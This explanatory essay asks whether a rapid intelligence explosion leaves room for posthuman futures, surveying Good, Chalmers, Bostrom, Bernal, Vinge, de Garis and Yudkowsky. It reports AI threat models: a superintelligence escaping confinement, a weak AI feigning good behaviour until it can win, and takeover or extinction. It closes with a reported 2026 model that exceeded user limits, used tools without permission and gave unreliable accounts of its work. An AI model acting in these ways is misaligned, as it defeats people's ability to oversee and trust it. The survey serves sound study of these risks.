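# Whether a rapid intelligence explosion leaves room for posthuman futures

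## What an intelligence explosion is and what a posthuman future would be

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve AI, raising its capabilities far faster than human researchers could. A posthuman is a being with at least one basic capacity, such as lifespan or intellect, far beyond what any present human can reach. An intelligence explosion could make posthumans possible because machines that outdid every human scientist might discover within a few years how to halt ageing or enhance a mind. These machines might also cause human extinction or leave people with no say in what happens next.

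### Good's argument

The argument for an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he argued that once a machine can design a better machine, people can hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. He thought that whether this led to utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled it, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

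*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) described a route to an intelligence explosion. People would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, spend many times more to reach that of a human baby, and then a little more to reach that of the baby Newton. They would educate the machine, teach it how its own parts work, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. If machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, he thought the main hope of an explosion would lie with "specially bred men and women", who might then work out how to get past it. Enhanced people were therefore part of the argument from early on, as a fallback.

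Most later writers quote the version of 1965. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The central passage, which the documentary maker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, quotes with its usually missing ending, runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
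2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat reads this as an admission that people will not know how to control the machine and will have to learn how from the machine. This safety plan is close to circular, since people could trust the machine's instructions only if it were already docile. Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer, complained in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* that Good had not followed the thought through, and that such a machine would not be humankind's tool any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

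In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restates the argument for an intelligence explosion, which he calls a "singularity", as three premises, so that critics can say which they reject. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that, soon after, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The third is that, soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise holds only if nothing stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to build others. Chalmers names disasters, disinclination and active prevention as things that might, so people could decide against an intelligence explosion.

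Whether AI advances past human level depends on how the first human-level AI is made. If engineers make it with a method they can easily improve, such as machine learning, improving the method will produce a smarter AI. Chalmers points out that human reproduction is not such a method, because doing it better does not produce smarter children.

The explosion depends on the last step, which assumes what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: whenever a system becomes more intelligent, its skill at designing other intelligent systems grows in proportion. If the thesis is true, each generation can build a successor that exceeds it by at least as much as it exceeded its own maker, and enough generations produce superintelligence. But if a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, which is too small to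 count as an explosion. The thesis could also fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because smarter systems may not be better designers. Good's argument doesn't rule out any of these possibilities. The current speed of AI progress is at best partial evidence for the thesis, because returns could still diminish later.

Chalmers also shows that the argument works without a single thing called intelligence, as long as there is one capacity that can be used to increase itself, such as programming ability, and a second capacity that people care about and that rises with the first. For posthuman futures, the second capacity is roughly medicine and brain science. If programming ability exploded while medicine lagged, perhaps because clinical trials still took years, people would still have the bodies they have today while living alongside extraordinarily capable machines.

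### How fast, how capable and to what end

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do. This definition is hard to apply in practice. The notes for an online *Superintelligence Reading Group* point out that by the time a machine matched humans at every mental skill, it would be far better than them at many, so it would not look "human-level". Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually every field. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use a higher threshold, and count an intelligence explosion as complete when systems far surpass biological humanity as a whole, which is much harder than surpassing any one person.

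Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts from days to a couple of years, and a slow one from many years to decades. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an online primer, describes a slow takeoff in which some people remain smarter than the machines for fifty years after AI reaches average human ability. People could use that time to work with AI systems as equals, test and retest their programming, and build institutions that promote cooperation, whereas a fast takeoff would leave at most a couple of years for this.

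Good's argument does not settle how fast a takeoff to expect. Chalmers used "soon after" to mean within decades, a deliberately cautious figure. He thought "within years" would not be unreasonable, and noted that some people would say days for the final step. Someone can therefore accept every premise and still expect a slow takeoff. Two forecasts he collected also show that predicted dates can be wrong. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a 1996 article, expected a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later dropped.

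Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what the people it affects would want. Good's instruction to give machines the aim of serving human beings is an early statement of this task, but it doesn't specify which human beings to serve or whether serving them includes changing them. The task would be easier if intelligence brought good values with it. Chalmers traces that hope to Kant, who held that a fully rational being would be fully moral, and contrasts it with a view he associates with Hume, that a system can have any goals however intelligent it is. He leans towards Hume without being certain. If Hume is right, we can't tell from an intelligence explosion alone whether the resulting machines would care about people's futures.

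### What a posthuman would be

The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*. A posthuman, for him, has at least one general central capacity that greatly exceeds the maximum any current human could attain without new technology. He lists three such capacities:

- Healthspan is the capacity to remain fully healthy, active and productive, in mind and body.
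- Cognition covers memory, reasoning and attention, along with special faculties such as those for music, humour and mathematics.
- Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to situations and other people.

One is enough. A person who stayed in perfect health for 400 years and was no cleverer than her neighbours would count. (Literary theorists use "posthuman" for something quite different, which does not matter here.)

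Bostrom's example of such a life begins with small improvements. Your bad knee heals, you remember names when you need them, you watch less television, and you take up the saxophone in a jazz band. All of this is still within the human range. Much later, on your 170th birthday, you feel stronger than ever. You have invented new art forms. You talk with your friends in a language that grew out of English and can express thoughts that unaugmented humans could not have. You play a game that mixes dance, humour and virtual reality and is more fun than anything you did in your first hundred years. You also still give time to an organisation that works to reduce the suffering of wild animals.

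Bostrom concedes that we can imagine little beyond that point. His essay *Transhumanist Values* compares our position to that of chimpanzees, who cannot understand human ambitions or philosophies. His thesis is also narrower than the birthday scene suggests. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that for most people now alive there is some way of becoming posthuman that could be good for them. He sets aside whether anyone can do it, what it would cost, and how it would affect society. So the essay gives a reason to want a posthuman future, but not to expect one from an intelligence explosion.

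People might become posthuman by several routes. One is biological, through drugs, gene editing or embryo selection. Implants would add computing parts to a living brain or link it to machines outside the skull. Uploading would run a detailed software copy of a particular person's brain. Chalmers counts whether that copy would be conscious or the same person among the hardest questions in philosophy.

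### Three outcomes under one name

People use the phrase "posthuman future" for at least three outcomes, and arguments about it often go wrong because the two sides have different ones in mind. In the first, people become posthuman. In the second, people stay as they are and live alongside far greater minds. In the third, there are machines and no people. Bostrom's wording is ambiguous. In 2008 he defined a posthuman as "a being" with a posthuman capacity, which could include a machine, while *Transhumanist Values* describes a radically enhanced human.

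Chalmers describes four options for people in a world with machines more intelligent than they are: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Extinction matches the outcome with machines and no people. In both isolation and inferiority, people live unchanged beside greater minds. The two sides barely interact under isolation, perhaps because one of them lives in its own virtual world, while under inferiority they share a world and people are the lesser party. Integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves, matches the future in which people change.

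He prefers integration, mostly because he objects to the other options. He sees isolation as a kind of cultural and technological isolationism that many would find unattractive. Inferiority may be unworkable, because the machines would almost certainly run enormously faster than people, and it threatens to make human lives matter much less. He grants that inferiority would look better if the machines valued human happiness above everything, but he still thinks being their peers is much preferable. However, he expects that people will probably have to give up the biological brain entirely to match the speed of nonbiological systems.

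Chalmers's options do not match the three outcomes exactly. The woman with 400 years of health and an ordinary mind is posthuman by Bostrom's definition but inferior by Chalmers's. Many people might be content with such a life. It is also possible that some people would integrate while others declined to.

### What counts as room

A future has room for people, in the sense that matters here, if it meets four conditions:

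1. People survive.
2. The means of enhancement reach them.
3. They choose whether and how fast to change.
4. Whoever results is still them.

A future can meet some of these conditions without meeting all of them. Suppose a superintelligence works out how to reverse ageing and sharpen minds, and doses everyone on Earth through the water supply. Nobody dies, and the treatment reaches the poorest village in the same month as the richest city. People keep their memories, friendships and temperament, so each is recognisably the same person afterwards. But nobody agreed to the treatment, and nobody could choose to wait ten years before having it. That future meets three conditions and fails on choice, even if most people are later glad of it.

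The condition about identity is the hardest to judge. Bostrom's essay discusses three reasons to doubt that becoming posthuman could be good for a person: it might not preserve personal identity, it might break commitments to particular people or projects, and it might end a way of life. A person could keep her identity yet break her commitments and lose her way of life. It is hard to say whether a posthuman who remembers her wedding perfectly but finds her husband's conversation unbearable meets the condition, and the word "still" does not settle it.

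Any verdict on a posthuman future also depends on the alternative. A posthuman future may be risky, but a human one is also unsafe for the people now alive, because without radical new medicine they will all die, nearly all of them within about a century. Bostrom calls this "the default route of aging, disease, and death", and suspects that most people would leave it if they were actually handed a pill that worked. Surveys are a poor guide to whether they would. In one he cites, only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, yet 64% of respondents to a later question said that reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no alcohol. The value of the extra years is also uncertain. In *What is transhumanism*, Bostrom wonders what Beethoven or Goethe might have become with continued health, and allows that they might have turned into rigid old grumps.

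The baseline looks different for humanity across generations, which can continue for a very long time even though each person dies after a normal lifespan. A claim that "people survive" therefore needs to specify which people. A cautious route that first offered enhancement in 2150 could meet all four conditions for people living then, but it would come too late for almost everyone alive today.

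## How futurists posed the question, from Bernal to Vinge

In 1929, thirty years before Good first argued for an intelligence explosion, the British physicist J. D. Bernal raised the question of who would get to become posthuman. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, he described people who rebuild their own bodies, and asked whether all of humanity would change or only part of it. His scheme did not involve superintelligent machines, and he gave it about an even chance of happening in some form.

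### Bernal's slow split

In Bernal's account, a person would spend sixty to a hundred and twenty years in an ordinary body, with plenty of time for dancing, poetry and love-making. Surgeons would then transfer the brain to a short cylinder, keep it alive with artificial organs, and connect its nerves to instruments and mechanical limbs. After some retraining, the person might live for three hundred or even a thousand years. Later, brains would link up electrically into compound minds, which could last indefinitely by replacing members as they died. Bernal called the account a fable, but he was serious about the direction of change it described.

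Bernal doubted that everyone would take part, pointing out that more fish stayed in the sea than ever left it. He guessed that the people who changed would be scientists, technicians and others who thought like them, perhaps ten per cent of the world's population. The rest would have peace and plenty, and would leave these useful fanatics alone. If they ever realised that something terrifying had happened, it would be too late for them to act.

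Bernal argued that earlier elites had never split off for good because aristocrats differed only superficially from everyone else and did not keep moving ahead, so the rest of society caught up. An elite that kept altering its own bodies could stay ahead. Science would still need talented recruits from every part of society, and scientists would still feel that they belonged to humanity, but Bernal expected both restraints on a split to weaken with time. After that, the altered people might reduce the numbers of the unaltered in self-defence, or move into space and leave the Earth to everyone else. The Earth could then become a "human zoo", run so cleverly that the people in it would not know that anyone was studying them.

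An intelligence explosion could compress all of this into a few years, and much of what protects people in Bernal's story depends on the change being slow. Nobody could count on sixty years of ordinary life before deciding whether to change. Outsiders could not join the leading group through education, because the transition would be over before a child could be educated. Bernal also expected surgeons to start altering bodies before anyone knew what this would do to minds, and warned that it might wreck the whole organism. If the changes took a century, later patients could learn from what happened to earlier ones, but if they took a few years, most people would have to decide before the results were known. The leading group would also consist of machines, which would have no loyalty to humanity unless their designers had managed to build it in.

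But a slow transition doesn't guarantee people a choice either. Bernal's unaltered majority has generations to object and still loses its say because it isn't paying attention.

### Vinge's essay of 1993

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, put dates on a fast version. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast has not yet run out. He listed four ways it might happen:

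- Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, could wake up as a superhuman entity.
- Links between people and computers could become so close that the users themselves would count as superhuman.
- Biologists could find ways to improve the human intellect.

Only the awakened computers leave people out. In the other cases, people are part of the network or become superhuman themselves, through close links with computers or through biology.

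Vinge expected the change to be fast because intelligence speeds up progress. Evolution tests a new design by letting animals live or die with it, while people can try out ideas in their heads, often thousands of times faster. Machines that did this even faster would speed up progress again, including progress towards more intelligent machines. He thought the posthuman era might begin a month or two after the first superhuman intelligence appeared, or even a day or two.

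Although he was optimistic about technology, Vinge admitted he would be more comfortable viewing these events from a thousand years away than from twenty. Such a delay would not necessarily make the transition slower, since the event could be just as abrupt in 2993. It would mainly spare people alive in 1993 from going through the event, but would also deny them any benefits.

Vinge saw no way to delay the change. Every advance in automation brings economic, military or even artistic advantages, so a government that banned the work would only ensure that someone else got there first. He also didn't expect people to keep a superhuman machine locked up. He argued that a prisoner whose jailers thought a million times more slowly would surely find a way out, given what felt to the prisoner like years to plan. But people could still influence how the change began, much as small things trigger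 large avalanches. That led him to intelligence amplification, raising the intelligence of people instead of building separate machine minds.

Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because in humans the hardest development problems are already solved. He believed that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed research on teams of people and computers playing chess together, on portable access to computers, and on direct links to the brain. He thought a link carrying 100 bits per second would greatly help some stroke patients, but that adding a fast connection to a brain's existing pathways would be far harder. He suggested that the hardware for a fast connection might have to be in place while the embryo's brain was forming,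 which would rule it out for anyone already born.

His argument shows that people start well ahead of machines, but not that brains are easier to improve than software. Chalmers's test is whether engineers can easily improve the method, and an evolved brain does not obviously pass it.

Vinge had also hoped that amplification would be clearly safer, but he admitted that it was not. Amplifying individuals would create what he called "a rather sinister elite". Humans evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one that began as human, though engineers might also build something worse. Still, the possibility is a good objection to assuming that a superintelligence would be safe because it used to be a person.

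He then asked what people should want if they could have anything, and answered that humans should become their own successors, with a knowledge of their roots to temper any injustice. People who remained unaltered would be treated kindly, and perhaps even given the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves. People could live as long as the universe lasted. This future closely resembles Bernal's zoo. In both, the unaltered people are comfortable and may be wrong about who is in charge. They survive as themselves but have little control over how the world around them changes.

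Even this best case worried Vinge. He thought a mind whose capacity never grew could not live forever in any real sense, because within a few thousand years it would only be repeating itself. It would therefore have to grow, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could have with its original self once it had become great enough. The later being would be everything the original was, and vastly more. Superhuman minds might also copy and merge pieces of themselves, which would make it unclear who had survived. Bernal had been calmer about this. He thought the members of a compound mind would keep their identities while sharing their memories, though neither man had any way to test his view.

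### The 1998 debate

The economist Robin Hanson wanted a more critical look at Vinge's claims, so he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). The discussion then moved for two weeks in September to the Extropians email list, a forum for people who wanted to use technology to overcome human limits.

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, identified timing as the central issue, since most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman AI and a world we can't picture might arrive within a billion years. Vinge expected the AI within decades and the unimaginable world a few years after that. Hanson took him to mean that faster processors speed up progress. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over the hundred thousand years up to about 1900, while human brains ran at the same speed. He added that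 computers became enormously faster during the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress.

Hal Finney, another member of the list, replied that computers might make little difference until they passed some threshold, after which their total power could far exceed that of all human brains. Hanson answered that even this assumption gives a doubling time of perhaps two years, which might be too slow for Vinge's scenario (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). That rate would still matter to the people living through it, since it means 32-fold growth in a decade. Hanson did not rule out much faster growth. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he estimated from historical trends that the world economy might switch to a fast growth mode in roughly another century and a half.

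Finney also suggested that new ideas might come out of laboratories far faster than society could absorb them. This would cause a "social shear", in which some people push forward as fast as they can, others hang back, and still others try to hold society together. He added that this kind of strain often ends catastrophically (Finney and Hanson, 1998). Hanson replied that economic growth had worked this way for a long time, because there are always more ideas than anyone can use, and the pace at which people absorb change has long limited growth.

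Hanson's reply works as long as new ideas need people to put them into practice. If machines could do this on their own, slow adopters would no longer hold back fast ones, and the gap between them could keep growing. Bernal's explanation of why aristocracies fail has a similar limit, since it depends on the people who are behind being able to catch up.

In 1998 Vinge ranked the possibilities by likelihood, though he called the exercise "really foolish". He put a very hard (that is, fast) takeoff first, and expected it to come from huge numbers of small networked processors. Second was no singularity at all, because people never learn to manage very complex software. Amplification, which he had called the easier road in 1993, tied for third with "Metaman", a gentle takeoff in which humanity and its machines grow into something like a single organism. He agreed that amplification might develop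 slowly, but thought it could be explosive once it happened.

Hanson complained that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon superhuman intelligence would come and how fast things would change afterwards, but was "not willing to elaborate on or defend them". This is a little harsh, because Vinge did argue for acceleration by comparing evolution, human thought and machine thought, although nobody could get a number of months or years from that comparison.

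Yudkowsky thought that with as much computing power as a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he could build a superhuman intelligence within five years, and that the singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. He expected rapid growth because of positive feedback, much as Good had. Damien Sullivan, another participant, pointed out that engineers already used computer chips to design better chips, and saw no reason why the next step should be explosive rather than merely exponential. Yudkowsky's five-year estimate rested mainly on his confidence in his own abilities, which the others on the list could not check.

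### De Garis's three camps

Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who later directed an artificial brain project in China, was more interested in politics. In 1989, four years before Vinge's essay, de Garis, in *What If AI Succeeds?*, predicted that the question of which species should be dominant would take over the global politics of the twenty-first century. De Garis, in *The Artilect War*, divides humanity into three camps according to what they think about building "artilects", his word for godlike artificial intellects:

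- Cosmists want to build them, and see this as the next step in evolution.
- Terrans want to stop them, because artilects might decide to wipe people out.
- Cyborgists, whom he also calls Cyborgs, want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains.

The Cyborgists hope to avoid the conflict by having everyone become an artilect, which would leave nothing to fight about. De Garis thinks they would make it worse, because Terrans would see little difference between an advanced cyborg and an artilect. The cyborg's added components would do vastly more processing than the brain they were attached to. In *The Coming Artilect War* (2012), de Garis imagines a mother who adds a single grain of this computing material to her newborn's brain, and says that she has in effect killed the baby. He assumes that the person is whichever part does the most computing, which is far from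 obvious. But many people might feel the same horror without accepting his reasoning, and that would be enough to start a conflict.

He expects a war late in this century that kills billions. The Terrans would have to strike while people and machines were still roughly equal in intelligence, because afterwards they would have no chance. His evidence for the war is weak. He gets the death toll by extending a line through the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. To show how divided people are, he cites votes at his own talks, which usually split between 60/40 and 40/60. Those audiences chose to attend a lecture on artilects, and his question gave them no Cyborgist option.

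De Garis had not always stressed the war. *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997) summarises an interview in which he imagined the Cosmists escaping into space and leaving the Earth to the Terrans, much as Bernal's altered people do.

### How much depends on speed

In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) thought that other enthusiasts had spent twenty years too focused on human-centred possibilities, such as amplification, uploading and virtual reality, which were only part of what was coming. Many of them found amplification "safe and comforting", because people who grew smarter along with the change might follow it as easily as past technological revolutions. Vinge replied that extreme amplification would not be especially safe if it happened abruptly, since humans are "naturally bloody-minded", but that it could also happen gradually. He offered one reason for machines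 to keep ordinary humans around as a good all-purpose backup, which is that disasters can happen to anyone. This is a reason to let some people survive, but not to enhance them or give them a say.

So for Vinge the safety of amplification depends largely on speed, but his worry about identity also applies to slow change. The tape-loop problem takes thousands of years to appear, and in 1998 he wrote that persistence of identity becomes a problem when change is "large enough or fast enough". He compared the change to an embryo becoming a child, which seems odd to call an enhancement even though the child includes everything the embryo was.

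Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about almost everything in the 1998 debate, but both treated speed as the main point of dispute. Some critics could accept an unknowable world in a million years but not soon, and Yudkowsky told them they were just choosing a speed they felt comfortable with. Hanson thought the difference between a billion years and a few years was what needed an argument. Finney cared more about differences in speed between groups of people than about the overall pace.

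De Garis and Bernal did not treat speed as decisive. For de Garis, speed determines how long the Terrans have to strike, but the conflict is about whether to build artilects at all, and a gradual transition gives both sides time to arm. Bernal thought the hardest obstacle was people's own desires and confusions, which they barely understand. He did not expect the danger to pass as people became wiser, because they would also want more and take greater risks. He added that people change as they get the future they want, and then want something new. Having more time to choose would not solve that problem, because people would still have changed somewhat by the time they had to live with their choice.

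## The view that a fast explosion shuts people out

In 1998, Yudkowsky was confident that he could build a superhuman intelligence. He now thinks that anyone who built one would kill everybody on Earth. *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) makes that case for a general audience. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

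A separate argument is that everyone could survive but have no say in the future. If AI systems think many times faster than people, they could make most of the important decisions before anyone had time to object. This speed argument could be right even if the extinction argument is wrong, and vice versa.

### Why the first failure would be the last

Together, the book and a later essay, Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability or Murphy's curse of oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), give an argument with four premises:

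1. Developers grow AI systems by training them, and a trained system's goals are not reliably the ones its developers wanted.
2. A superintelligence whose goals left people out would have other uses for the Earth and its sunlight, and would easily win any conflict.
3. Developers can safely test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and a method that works on those may fail on stronger ones.
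4. After a bad enough failure with a superintelligence, nobody is left to try again.

Yudkowsky concludes that developers would have to get alignment right the first time it really mattered, using lessons from systems that differed in important ways. He thinks a superintelligence would understand what people want, but he doubts that it would care.

His example for the third premise is that you can't find out whether someone is safe with a billion dollars by lending them ten. An intelligent thief would return the ten dollars, so the test can fail even if the person doesn't change between the two loans. In the same way, a weak AI that reasoned well would know that it couldn't win a fight with humanity, so its good behaviour would be little evidence of what it would do if it could win.

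Even systems with no intentions can behave differently outside a test. NASA spent $813 million on the Mars Observer probe and lost contact with it in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA's engineers understood the relevant physics very well, but no test on the ground could reproduce the whole flight. Yudkowsky thinks AI developers are in a far worse position. He compares them to medieval alchemists, who had many recipes that worked but could not predict which new ones would work.

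### Where speed comes in

A fast explosion strengthens the third premise. Suppose ten years separate the strongest AI that couldn't kill everyone from the weakest one that could. Developers might train and study dozens of systems in between, each slightly more capable than the last. If six months separate them, developers might study only one or two, and would have to extrapolate much further from what they had seen.

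The other premises don't depend on speed. Poor control over a system's goals is a problem at any pace, and extinction is just as permanent if it takes twenty years. Yudkowsky complains that critics keep treating his argument as a claim that a superintelligence would win instantly. His counterexample is the fall of France in 1940. The French had begun the Maginot Line, their chain of border forts, eleven years earlier. They expected a German force to take at least three days, and more probably a week, to cross the Ardennes forest, leaving time to move troops there. The Germans crossed it faster. Their battalions still arrived one after another, but France could not learn from the first and rebuild the line before the next came. Several readers disputed his military history, though mostly not in ways that affect this point.

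Another reader restated the problem in terms of control theory, where a system becomes unrecoverable when it goes off course faster than its controller can notice and correct. This defines "too fast" more usefully than a number of months does. A ten-year takeoff would be too fast if developers needed fifteen years to learn how to fix its faults, but a two-year takeoff might be manageable if they could find and fix faults within weeks.

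### A million years in three

The speed argument doesn't need hostile goals, or even superintelligence. Its most extreme version comes from a reader's comment beneath *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds*, a 2023 essay on brain–computer interfaces, devices that pass signals directly between a brain and a computer. The commenter estimates that only one to four years would separate the first AGI capable of open-ended research from an AI civilisation a million years old, counted in years of thinking. The steps are roughly these:

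- In the first year, AGIs think 20 to 100 times faster than people, so they do 20 to 100 years of research.
- Better algorithms raise the speed-up to at least 1,000, so the second year contains 1,000 years of research.
- The AGIs use that time to design specialised chips, which raise the speed-up to somewhere between 10,000 and 1,000,000.

With the highest figures, the total after three calendar years is 100 + 1,000 + 1,000,000, or just over a million years, nearly all of it from the third year. With the lowest figures, the total is only 11,020 years, and reaching a million would take about 99 more calendar years. The claim therefore depends on chips that run minds about a million times faster than brains do.

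A figure that high is usually based on transistor speed. MIRI, citing Bostrom, notes that transistors operate more than a million times faster than neurons, but a thought takes a great many operations. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an essay from when Nvidia's H100 was its latest AI chip, makes this objection. It puts the human brain at about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second, roughly the same as an H100, and concludes that there was no meaningful sense in which the models of the time thought faster than people. They did write faster. At fifty tokens (fragments of words) a second, a model produces about 18,000 lines of code in an hour. But output speed is a poor measure of thinking speed, since by that measure a pocket calculator thinks faster than either a person or a model. A better measure is how long a machine takes to finish the same work to the same standard.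 The commenter assumed the starting figure of 20 to 100 instead of measuring it.

But people could lose their say at much lower speeds. The table shows how much thinking time an AI would have while people did ordinary things.

| Speed-up | While people sleep for eight hours | While a parliament takes six months over a law | Calendar time for a million years of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 week | 10 years | 50,000 years |
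| 100 | 1 month | 50 years | 10,000 years |
| 1,000 | 11 months | 500 years | 1,000 years |
| 10,000 | 9 years | 5,000 years | 100 years |
| 1,000,000 | 900 years | 500,000 years | 1 year |

If AI systems worked 100 times faster than people, they would do fifty years of work in the six months that a quick legislature might take to draft and pass a law. That would be enough to shut most people out of most decisions, even if the systems were nothing like a million-year-old civilisation.

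Another reader objected that the comparison should be with all of humanity, since billions of people think at once. The commenter replied that perhaps 100,000 to a million people matter for scientific progress, and that running that many copies of an AGI seems feasible. This is plausible if an AGI needs little more hardware than a language model, but nobody knows how much it would need.

Physical work is a better reason to expect delay. The commenter accepts that building the computers and power stations could take up most of the calendar time. Medicine is also slow, since clinical trials take years unless simulation can replace most of them. People might therefore have longer to decide about enhancement than about anything the machines could do in software.

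Speed also doesn't stop a machine from waiting. A system that thought a million times faster than its owner could still ask a question and wait for the answer. The commenter's research estimate assumes that the AGIs have "the agency to do so", and the commenter says that people keep control only if, for a couple of years, nobody anywhere in the world allows this. So the speed argument depends on whether everyone who runs a fast system would make it wait. Anyone who did would fall behind competitors who let their systems run ahead, and that pressure could shut people out in a slow takeoff too.

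### Objecting to the order

Many of the people who make these arguments want posthuman ambitions to succeed, though the arguments can look like a defence of ordinary human life against those ambitions. Yudkowsky was on the Extropians mailing list in the 1990s, and MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* names brain emulation, biological enhancement and brain–computer interfaces as other ways to reach greater-than-human intelligence.

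Yudkowsky's essay illustrates his position by imagining that someone asks an aerospace engineer to make a highly contagious virus that rewrites everyone's genome so that they stop ageing. He describes the goal as a great benefit to all humans. He objects that nobody knows what a working virus would look like, so a sensible engineer would refuse to start, and would certainly refuse to infect the whole planet to find out. He thinks people understand ageing much better than they understand what happens inside a language model.

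The speed argument also concerns the order of events. The commenter wants people to remain the only agents until some of them have moved to a substrate, such as a computer, that runs at a speed similar to the machines'. Machines that thought at a thousand times human speed would be much less alarming if some people already did too.

Enhancing people before building advanced AI does not remove the danger that humanity gets only one try. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, a reader asks about the possibility that engineered people turn out to be brilliant psychopaths and try to kill everyone else. The reply is that this would be a much easier problem than AI, but that a single failure could still be final.

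Accepting the extinction argument also doesn't commit anyone to stopping AI for good. *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* notes that even people who predict an AI takeover tend to want research halted only until certain conditions are met, such as a detailed understanding of how neural networks work. The length of the halt matters a great deal to anyone hoping to benefit from superintelligence. Bostrom replies that the people now alive will die of something else if superintelligence isn't built.

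### Learning from smaller failures

Most critics of the extinction argument expect developers to learn a lot before any system is dangerous enough to kill everyone. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay collected several examples. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects to learn a great deal from "experiments and trial and error". Sam Marks, another researcher, suggests that AI systems may start deceiving people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to practise handling deception. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) ties the critical try to the first point, if any, at which AI systems gain a decisive advantage over humanity. People can survive earlier failures and learn from them.

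Yudkowsky's defenders answer that the critics have shown only that developers will learn something from weaker systems, which he never denied. He claims that they won't learn enough. The disagreement is therefore about how well lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. Neither side has a measurement of this, and one critic says the essay's historical analogies can't supply one.

One reader points out that an alignment failure is fatal only if it produces a system that schemes for power. A superintelligence that cheated on its tasks, or pursued a muddled version of what its developers meant, might do a lot of damage without trying to stop anyone from switching it off. Yudkowsky accepts that some mistakes with a superintelligence would be survivable, but he is concerned with the ones that wouldn't be.

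Passing the test once may not be enough either. Suppose that the first superintelligent system carries a one-in-two chance of catastrophe, the next one in three, the next one in four, and so on, and that these risks are independent. Although each system is safer than the last, the chance of surviving ten of them is only 1 in 11, and the chance of surviving a hundred is 1 in 101. The risk has to fall faster than that to leave a good chance of surviving indefinitely. An early success could change these odds, though, because an aligned superintelligence could help make later ones safe.

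Others expect there to be many competing systems, none of which could take over by itself. *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds* argues that a single dominant AI would need rapid self-improvement, for which there was little evidence in 2023. Improving a system that is one large trained network means training a successor, which takes a lot of computing power and time. Software wrapped around a network is quicker to change, so it might improve faster. Yudkowsky replies that a group of misaligned superintelligences would bargain with each other, and none would have a reason to spare the Earth as part of the deal. I don't think this settles the matter for early systems, which might be too weak or too dependent on people to make such a deal. But having many systems is reassuring only if at least some of them are on people's side.

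The remaining possibility is that alignment is easier than Yudkowsky thinks. The same 2023 essay found alignment much easier than expected in systems near or slightly above human level. *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* adds that engineers don't need a hundred attempts to build a bridge that stands up. Engineers can do this because they have a theory of why bridges stand up, so the comparison helps the optimists only if AI developers can get a similar theory in time.

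Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* disputes the first premise. It argues that a language model only predicts text, and that the parts of an AI agent that set goals and make plans are ordinary software that engineers design and can inspect. If so, developers would have much more control over a system's goals than Yudkowsky and Soares claim.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a different objection, that predictions of doom can't be falsified. This is partly fair, because nobody can safely test what happens when a superintelligence is able to kill everyone. But people can check whether developers reliably get the conduct they train for, and whether they catch the failures in time.

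### What developers found in 2026

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them, but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this could be unsafe, and gave less reliable accounts of what it had done.

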